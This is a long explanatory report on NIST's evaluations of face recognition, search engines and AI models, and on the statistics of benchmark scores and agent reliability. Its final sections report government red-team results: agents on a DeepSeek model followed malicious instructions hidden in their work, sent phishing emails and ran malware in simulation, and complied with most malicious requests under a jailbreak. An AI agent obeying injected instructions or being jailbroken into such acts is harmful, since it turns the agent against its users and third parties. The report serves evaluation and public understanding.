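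Results have improved since then. In NIST's July 2024 search results, with false positives held to a set rate, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). That figure is directly comparable with the 2018 figures only if the photos, database size and false-positive limit are the same. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that by August 2026 the gaps between developers had narrowed and vendors were competing on harder conditions, such as faces in profile. The French company IDEMIA says its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors in visa searches than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

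### Errors that differ between groups

An average over millions of pairs can hide large differences between groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) reported results for 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photos, with records of people's sex, age, and race or country of birth.

The largest differences were in false matches. Many algorithms confused two people from East Asia, or from West or East Africa, 10 to 100 times as often as they confused two Eastern Europeans. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and old people than among middle-aged adults. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. False non-match rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from China didn't have higher false match rates for East Asian faces, which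 suggests that training data is part of the cause, though NIST didn't test that directly. In searches, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives.

A threshold that produces one false match in a million for one group may produce one in 10,000 for another. If the operator raises the threshold to protect the second group, the system will reject more rightful passport holders from both groups. False matches at a passport gate mainly weaken security, but in a police search they can make an innocent person a suspect.

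Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these differences remained in the September 2026 results even though the leading algorithms had changed. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, describes gaps of around a thousandfold at a single threshold in NIST's later data. Citing another NIST report, it adds that false non-match rates differ more between algorithms than between demographic groups, so buyers gain more by choosing a good algorithm. This is true, but it doesn't address the large gaps, which are in false matches.

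### Masks

During the pandemic in 2020, masks covered the lower half of many faces that this software had to recognize. NIST had no large collection of masked faces, so it drew masks digitally onto photos it already had. It used about 6 million photos of a million people to test 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Developers such as Neurotechnology could then compare their results on border photos with and without masks.

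NIST published the first results in July 2020. Masks raised the best algorithms' false non-match rate from about 0.3% to about 5%, with false matches held to one in 100,000. Many otherwise capable algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors, and black masks caused more than light blue ones. Later that year NIST tested newer algorithms, and some developers had reduced their errors by as much as a factor of ten. By November 2021, NIST (2021) listed masks among its regular reports on face recognition, with a new edition due that month.

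NIST could respond within months because it already had the photos, the computers and the developers' software, and only had to draw masks on the photos. A drawn mask is a rough substitute for a real one, which can slip, wrinkle or have a pattern. But photographing a million people in real masks would have taken too long to help anyone choosing software that summer.

### From campaigns to continuous testing

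NIST used to test face recognition in campaigns several years apart. Developers submitted software by a deadline, NIST wrote a report, and buyers relied on it until the next campaign, by which time it could be badly out of date. The 2018 results showed that the best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first about 18 times as often as the best algorithm of 2018.

In 2017 NIST opened its 1:1 test to new entries year-round. The April 2019 report (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) was the fifteenth edition since June 2017, or about one every six weeks. The search test followed in fall 2019, when NIST began updating that test's report continuously. By contrast, NIST tested fingerprint search in 2012 and didn't relaunch the test until 2025, according to Biometric Update, which quotes an executive at one entrant calling the new evaluation "highly needed".

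Developers may enter the main face tests once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). The limit keeps the workload manageable and protects the hidden data, because each published score reveals a little about the photos used. A developer that could enter daily might make small random changes to its algorithm, keep those that raised its score and gradually fit the software to photos it had never seen. Three entries a year are too few to make this worth much effort.

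NIST also changes its test rules over time. It closed its iris search test for a month from October 30, 2026, to start requiring software to process each image in under two seconds on a specified processor. Developers must do well in the 1:1 test before they can enter the face search test, and *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST set a new minimum for that 1:1 test in October 2026. This requirement saves NIST from running weak algorithms against millions of faces, but it also means the published results cover fewer of the bad products a buyer might encounter. NIST has also planned to compare photos taken 20 years apart, up from 10 to 12 years, according to Biometric Update.

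### Judging search engines by pooling

NIST's yearly text retrieval tests, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), start without an answer key. People judge which documents are relevant only after the systems have responded.

NIST gives research teams a collection of documents and a set of topics, often 50, each describing what a user wants to find. The teams run their search systems on their own computers and send back a ranked list of documents for each topic. This test is blind in a different way, because the teams have all the questions and documents but the answers don't exist yet.

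Judging 500,000 documents for each of 50 topics would take 25 million decisions, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person at 30 seconds each. NIST uses pooling instead. It takes the top documents from each team's list, often the first 100, removes duplicates and gives the rest to human assessors. If a typical pool for a topic has 1,500 documents, the 50 topics require 75,000 decisions, which a handful of people can make in a few weeks.

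A tiny pool shows where this can go wrong. Say that the topic is ferry safety, three systems return these lists, and NIST pools the top two documents from each:

| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ferry report | harbor map | tourist guide |
| B | harbor map | inquest | ferry report |
| C | safety law | ferry report | crew memo |

The pool contains the ferry report, harbor map, inquest and safety law. No assessor reads the crew memo, and the scoring treats unread documents as irrelevant, so C gets no credit for finding it even if it is exactly what the user needed. The problem is worse for later systems. If a search engine built in five years works on a new principle and finds useful documents that A, B and C all missed, every one of them will count against it.

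In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel studied how much this affected TREC's results. He found that the ranking of systems appeared reliable, but that pooling had probably missed many relevant documents, so the systems' recall was lower than reported. Pooling was therefore good enough for comparing the systems of the day. It is less clear whether old judgments are fair to today's language models, and researchers have since re-judged some of the collections.

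TREC is divided into tracks, each with its own task and organizers. Researchers propose new tracks, and a program committee decides each year which to run. The original task, searching news and government documents, ended in 1999, when results had leveled off and eight years of test collections were available. A track on answering factual questions ran from 1999 to 2007, and one on spam from 2005 to 2007. A video track began in 2001 and became a separate series, TRECVID, in 2003. In 2020 NIST and several partners set up TREC-COVID, which ran five rounds of tests between April and July on searching the rapidly growing coronavirus research. Most benchmarks have no such routine for retiring old tests, and people keep citing them long after they stop being informative.

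### A blind test for general AI models

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the agency's newest blind test, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST announced it on July 27, 2026, and the evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. It tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. People use these models for many kinds of work, so NIST began with three unrelated tasks.

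In the quantum-dot test, a model looks at part of a diagram from a tiny semiconductor device that traps single electrons. It must give the probabilities that the device holds zero, one or two dots. NIST (2026) lists 641 images. An algorithm labeled them, and four experts checked them independently. In the genome test, the model sees an image of a person's DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, which are places where that DNA differs from a reference genome. It decides whether the whole list is right. NIST (2026) chose 10,000 images from difficult parts of the genome. In the public safety test, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. NIST (2026) used scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance.

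Organizations can take part by providing data as well as models. A hospital or laboratory with an unpublished dataset can offer it along with a task, and NIST will measure leading models on it. That could give NIST far more hidden tests than its own staff could build, though NIST would have to keep a data provider that also builds models well away from the test that uses its data. Anyone who accepts the rules and signs the agreement may enter, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but not secret material.

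The program has four phases. NIST will accept "a very limited number" of new tests and models in phase 1 and a small number in phase 2, when it wants a wider variety of tasks. It plans to expand to large numbers in phase 3 and keep expanding in phase 4 as needs change. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically, but gives no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on who takes part (NIST, 2026). It will queue models in the order they arrive. It also plans to keep a public leaderboard that names the models, and its *AITE Overview* promises a summary report at least once a year.

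### The first scores

The first results that NIST posted are for one open-source model from fall 2025, which it calls only "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives its score on each test with a 95% confidence interval, and lower is better on all three:

| Test | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Genome variants | 0.5606 | 0.5492 to 0.5721 |
| Public safety | 0.0688 | 0.0309 to 0.104 |

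NIST doesn't report what a program that ignored the images would score, so the results are hard to interpret without calculating that baseline. The genome score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a wrong list and how often it rejects a right one. A program that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. The model scored 0.56, which is worse by more than chance can explain. Reversing all its answers would improve its score to 0.44.

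The quantum-dot score is the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. A program that always answered "one third each" would score at most 0.22, so the model did worse here too. But the model may still have learned something from the images. A model that was always completely certain and picked the right state 60% of the time would also score about 0.27, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

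The public safety score is the most puzzling. NIST's formula treats one false alarm as being as costly as 20 misses and assumes that 1% of scenes show an emergency. After it adjusts the scale so that a program that never raises an alarm scores 1, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A model that caught every emergency but raised a false alarm in one out of 100 quiet scenes would score 19.8, nearly 20 times worse than a program that did nothing. Penalizing false alarms this heavily may suit a control room with thousands of cameras, but it is surprising for emergencies. If 0.0688 is on this adjusted scale, the model did very well, because one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66, so it must have raised none and missed about 7% of emergencies. On the unadjusted scale, the same figure would be nearly seven times as bad as never raising an alarm. The test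 plan makes the adjusted score the final one, so the model probably did well, but the results page doesn't specify the scale.

NIST warns that results on these few tasks "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. It thinks some generalization may become possible after many more tests. For now, the three scores are best seen as results from a trial of the testing process.

### What secrecy cannot fix

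Hidden data stops a developer from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't make the task broader. Grother and colleagues cautioned that the near-perfect results of 2018 applied only to searches for mugshots among other mugshots. In AITE's public safety test, someone has already picked out the start, middle and end of each possible emergency. A real monitoring system would have to find those moments itself in hours of video.

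The tests also cover only organizations that choose to enter. In 2018, most universities active in face recognition did not enter, nor did a number of companies that claimed to offer it. Entrants may submit a prototype that differs from the product they sell. According to Biometric Update, NIST was preparing a report on this difference. A city that buys face recognition because the vendor ranks high in NIST's tables should therefore ask whether it is getting the algorithm that NIST tested.

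Entry is free, so NIST bears most of the cost, though developers have to pay their own engineers to adapt the software. A computer upgrade halted the face and iris tests for just over a month in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the data harder to catch, because outsiders can't inspect it. In 2019, NIST replaced the mugshots it had used in the 1:1 test for about two years with a set that had much more reliable identity labels (NIST, 2019). Measured false non-match rates fell substantially, because some of the errors NIST had attributed to algorithms were errors in its own data. Two years later, NIST found that its search data included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photos hanging on the wall behind the person (NIST, 2021). Correcting for these lowered every algorithm's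 miss rate. Developers would probably have noticed such images sooner if the data had been public.

The most serious problem for AITE is where the model runs. A face recognition company can send NIST a compiled library, so the test photos never leave the agency's computers. Developers of the most capable AI models generally keep them on their own servers and let customers send in questions. To test such a model through that service, NIST would have to send the company its hidden images. The company could keep them, and if its next model did better, nobody outside could easily tell whether the model had improved or had been trained on the test images.

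NIST doesn't specify in its published rules whether a model may stay on its developer's servers. Any model that works with NIST's interface and meets its criteria may enter. Open-weight models avoid the problem because NIST can run them itself, but a leaderboard limited to them would leave out many of the models people use most. NIST could make developers promise not to store the images, but it would have little way to check. It could also use each set of images only once for models it can't run itself. For the quantum-dot test, that would require finding several hundred new diagrams each time and asking experts to check them all.

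## What a benchmark score does and does not show

If NIST replaced every diagram in its quantum-dot test, a model's score would probably change a little even if the model stayed the same, because the new set might be slightly easier or harder. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two meanings of "accuracy" that evaluators often mix up. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

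Evaluators usually use the share of correct answers to estimate both a model's accuracy on the existing diagrams and its accuracy on other diagrams, but the two estimates need different margins of error. The margin for the existing diagrams only has to account for the model answering differently next time. The margin for other diagrams also has to account for the existing ones being unusually easy or hard.

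Either target can be the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only thing to measure is how well the candidate knows the list. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) adds the case of comparing two models on the same published problems. But most people who quote a coding score want to know how well the model handles code that isn't in the benchmark, so they need generalized accuracy.

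### Two margins of error

Say that a model has some probability p of answering a given item correctly, and that p differs from item to item. The calculation needs two quantities:

- B, the between-item variance, is the variance of p across items. It is large when the model finds some items easy and others nearly impossible.
- W, the within-item variance, is the average of p(1 − p). It is zero if the model always passes or always fails each item, and it grows as the model becomes less predictable.

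For a test with n items and K trials per item, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the score under both readings:

- benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)
- generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The extra term, B/n, comes from the choice of questions. It doesn't depend on K, the number of times each question is asked, so repeating the same questions cannot reduce it.

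Suppose a model scores 85% on 198 questions with five trials each, and that B is 0.0975 and W is 0.03. The margins are then:

- benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(0.03/990) = 1.1 points
- generalized accuracy: 1.96 × √(0.0975/198 + 0.03/990) = 4.5 points

The evaluator can report 85% give or take 1.1 points for these questions, but only 85% give or take 4.5 for questions like them. With the same B and W, other designs would give these margins:

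| Items | Trials per item | Benchmark margin | Generalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 198 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 198 | 100 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 792 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Running each of the 198 questions 100 times shows almost exactly how well the model does on those questions, but adds very little information about how it would do on others. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin of error in estimating its performance on those other questions.

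Evaluators need at least two trials per item to estimate B and W separately, because a single wrong answer could come from a hard question or bad luck. They also should not treat all 990 answers as independent. Doing so gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy and half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found errors of nearly the same size in real data when they ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Intervals that assumed independence were typically 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set and 2.05 times too narrow for new problems.

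Grouped questions cause a similar mistake. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question on it wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the margin of error with and without accounting for this grouping. The correct margin, which accounts for it, was three times as wide.

### When one model beats another

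Suppose a rival model scores 88% on the same 198 questions, also with five trials each, and has a W of 0.03 and a B of 0.0756. The three-point gap on these questions has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the rival is better at this benchmark.

Whether it is better at similar questions depends partly on how far the two models struggle with the same ones. If they do, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the gap. The variance of the gap is

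(B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/n + (W₁ + W₂)/(nK)

where C is the covariance of the two models' success probabilities across items. If those probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 4.4 points and the evaluator hasn't shown that the rival is better beyond this benchmark. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin falls to 2.4 points and the three-point lead holds up.

Miller recommends this paired comparison because it requires no extra testing when both models have answered the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated trials lowers this to between two and four points for typical pairs of models.

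Leaderboards rarely include this calculation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of 15 neighboring pairs could have been in either order, including the pairs within the top three.

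### Separating ability from difficulty

NIST's report also promotes a method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form, the model is one equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here a is the AI model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and p is the probability of a correct answer. The left side, called the logit, turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, 62% at difficulty 1.5 and 12% at difficulty 4. For an AI model with an ability of 1, the chances are 73%, 38% and 5%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 15 percentage points on the easy item, 24 on the middle one and 7 on the hard one, so the difference between two models' raw scores depends partly on which items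 the test includes.

The model is "mixed" because it treats item difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, but can estimate each AI model's ability as a fixed number. After fitting the equation, an evaluator can average p over the whole distribution of difficulties to get generalized accuracy.

NIST tried this on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (198 hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual method of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Repeated trials narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy,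 the usual method gave intervals that were much too wide. NIST adds that some models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, like the two invented models above.

NIST estimated that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had labeled each item by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the typical question was about equally hard for the models at every level. NIST suggests that models and people may struggle with different things, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. In either case, a developer who reports a good score on "expert-level" questions is relying on a label that didn't predict difficulty for these models.

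The GLMM also separates variation between questions (B) from variation across repeated trials of the same question (W), which can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the logic problems, they were more likely to change their answer from one trial to the next. A user could reduce these inconsistent errors by asking several times and taking the majority answer, but that would do little for a table problem that the model nearly always gets wrong.

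The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and at least one of them looks doubtful. A simple GLMM assumes that, after accounting for model ability and item difficulty, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested this kind of assumption on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They found that results on some items remained linked under every structure they tried. Such links mean a benchmark contains less independent information than its number of items suggests, so its intervals may be too narrow. NIST says that a GLMM gives evaluators some ways to check its assumptions, and they should probably use them before reporting the narrower intervals.

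### Similar to what?

Generalized accuracy makes sense only if the benchmark's items represent some larger population. The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from that population, like voters a pollster draws from a register, but few benchmark designers choose items in a similar way.

GPQA-Diamond's designers, for example, started with 448 expert-written questions and kept the 198 that two other experts had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had answered wrongly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). These questions were not sampled from an existing list of hard science questions, so the closest thing to a population is every question that similar experts might have written and that would have passed the same filter. A margin of 4.5 points would account for chance in that process, but not for the difference between such questions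 and the ones a working chemist asks.

Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Relying on such data can bias a score in ways that no margin of error covers. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score there wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers.

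Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They took the newest problems from a programming website, so their set is closer to a complete count of one period's problems than to a random sample. They call treating the set as a sample from a larger population "an idealisation" and also report the result for the fixed benchmark.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the more basic objection that the same correct answers fit many descriptions of the wider population of questions. A model that does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions where someone supplies the text. More questions of the same kind can't show which description is right, because both predict the same results. They predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find current case law by itself. Reynolds cites legal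 research products that vendors advertised as free of invented answers because of how they were built. A later evaluation found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

Generalized accuracy is still useful. When someone makes a claim about new questions, the wider margin nearly always reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one, but it is best treated as a minimum. Questions "similar to those in the benchmark" can only mean questions made in the same way, and any other kind adds further uncertainty. An agency that tests a model on its own files has a firmer basis for generalizing, because those files are a real population. The heating agency, for example, could number last year's benefit applications and draw 1,000 at random.

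### Getting the same result twice

Both margins concern averages. Someone who lets an agent handle refunds also needs to know whether it will treat the same request the same way tomorrow. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can differ in this respect. One completes the same six tasks out of ten every time, so its owner can keep the other four away from it. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its owner can't predict which ones it will fail.

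*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. If p is known exactly, the measure equals 1 − 4W, so an evaluator who follows NIST's advice to separate B from W already has most of what is needed to report it.

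This is one of twelve metrics that the Princeton team, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, groups under four headings:

| Property | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes varied noticeably in all models |
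| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Confidence became more accurate on average, but didn't reliably identify the failures |
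| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules |

They tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random. Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, an average of the first three properties, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

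The comparison between accuracy and reliability is inexact. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so an average that includes them had little room to rise. Other weights would give a different trend. The τ-bench results also depend on only 26 tasks, so the generalized margin for a model that scores 80% could be around 15 points. Still, the finding that agents often fail tasks they have shown they can do doesn't depend on the weights, and it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

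In March 2026 the researchers presented these results to NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, with data on 14 models from more than 500 benchmark runs. The later published version of the paper covers 15 models and corrects an error in how the consistency calculation was stated. In the comment, the researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective, alongside capability. They pointed out that NIST's risk management framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI, whereas the draft discusses repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

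The researchers wanted changes at every stage of the draft. Evaluators would choose benchmarks that allow repeated runs and altered conditions, ask agents how confident they are, and report how results vary between runs on each task. They would also report the worst failures, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one error in an average. And they would state whether a claim applies to an agent that works alone or one whose output a person checks. In the researchers' example, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be fine for a programmer who reviews each suggestion but inadequate for issuing refunds by itself.

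The request is reasonable, and an evaluator who already runs five trials per item can report consistency without any further runs. But rewording every task and injecting faults would multiply the cost of an evaluation, so a small agency might fairly decide to do that only for agents that will act without supervision.

### More tasks or more trials

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. Under the formula, testing more tasks is the better choice for estimating a single model's generalized accuracy. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals of Zhou and colleagues by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems added almost no information. Verified new problems can be expensive, however, and Zhou and colleagues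 calculate that a second run becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Their models ran at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, and repetition would help more at higher temperatures.

Trials matter more when an evaluator compares two versions of the same system, because the same tasks are hard for both versions and most of the variance between tasks cancels out. The remaining variance comes mostly from the randomness of each run, which can be large for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites that study's calculation that detecting a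 two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36.

Rankings can be steadier than scores if the systems are far enough apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, the leading agent scored between 32.7% and 40.2% across three rounds but came first each time. The agents in second and last place also kept their positions, and only agents with close scores changed places.

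Measuring an agent's long-run consistency requires both a range of tasks and repeated trials of each, because agents with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has only a 0.2% chance of doing the same task correctly 60 times in a row, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the other will achieve this on 90% of tasks. Running every task 60 times is expensive. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates such figures from five trials per task by fitting a curve to how success rates vary between tasks. On 3,600 science questions, this reduced the average error from 13.7 points to 1.4. On a mathematics test with only 30 tasks, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

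For rankings of the underlying models, neither more tasks nor more trials may be enough. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks with a mixed model that also includes the scaffold, the software around each model. They calculate how reliable a ranking is on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(ts))

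M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is from models being better at different tasks, S is from models suiting different scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(ts) toward zero but does not change S/s.

In their data, the scaffold term, S/s, was often the main problem. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. But rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.93 on all nine benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. These are projections, and most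 of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are very uncertain.

A buyer choosing between two finished products can mostly ignore the scaffold problem, because each product comes with its own scaffold. A developer that says its model browses the web better than a rival's should test both models with several scaffolds, which will probably improve the evidence more than adding another thousand tasks.

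## Testing frontier models and the people who use them

Anyone can run a benchmark on a publicly available model. NIST's frontier AI center also wants to test unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards switched off, but it can do that only if the developer agrees.

### What developers agree to

The center signs memorandums of understanding with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. By March 2026 NIST listed three with frontier laboratories, as well as agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration. The memorandums with companies give the center access to models before and after release and waive the company's terms of service, which would otherwise hinder jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The center shares its results confidentially so that the company can fix weak points.

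The center has separate research and data agreements with organizations that build tests or study AI, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Scale AI. Through these agreements, it gets private benchmarks and data on how AI use is spreading, and it can share benchmarks it has improved.

The center's tests of general ability run automatically and cover software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For security tests in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, it brings in experts from other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In March 2026 the center chaired the taskforce, and the other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce sends its findings to the parts of the government that deal with national security.

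The public sees little of this work. The center has published detailed results for Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan requires where appropriate. American models appear in those reports mainly for comparison. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak confidential until the developer has fixed it, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a developer acted on a bad result, or whether the center tested an unreleased American model as thoroughly as a Chinese one.

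A newer federal arrangement is even less open. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said on August 3 that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Without those details, a developer could say it follows the framework, and its customers would not know what tests, if any, it had to pass.

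### DeepSeek in 2025

On September 30, 2025, the center, then called CAISI, released a comparison of Chinese and American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and other agencies.

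The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. The security gaps were larger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

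Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI itself was more careful and called the results preliminary, according to the news site MeriTalk. Some of the scores appear in a table that CAISI published that December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

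| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

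GPT-5 was clearly ahead of V3.1. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights, on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's full table, and it beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. Lutnick's description fits the best American model much better than American models in general. A company that needs open weights would have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

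The cost comparison has a similar problem. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported this as DeepSeek costing more than "leading U.S. models". The cheaper model was GPT-5 mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. Comparing DeepSeek with the cheapest American model that performs similarly is reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was cheaper than DeepSeek.

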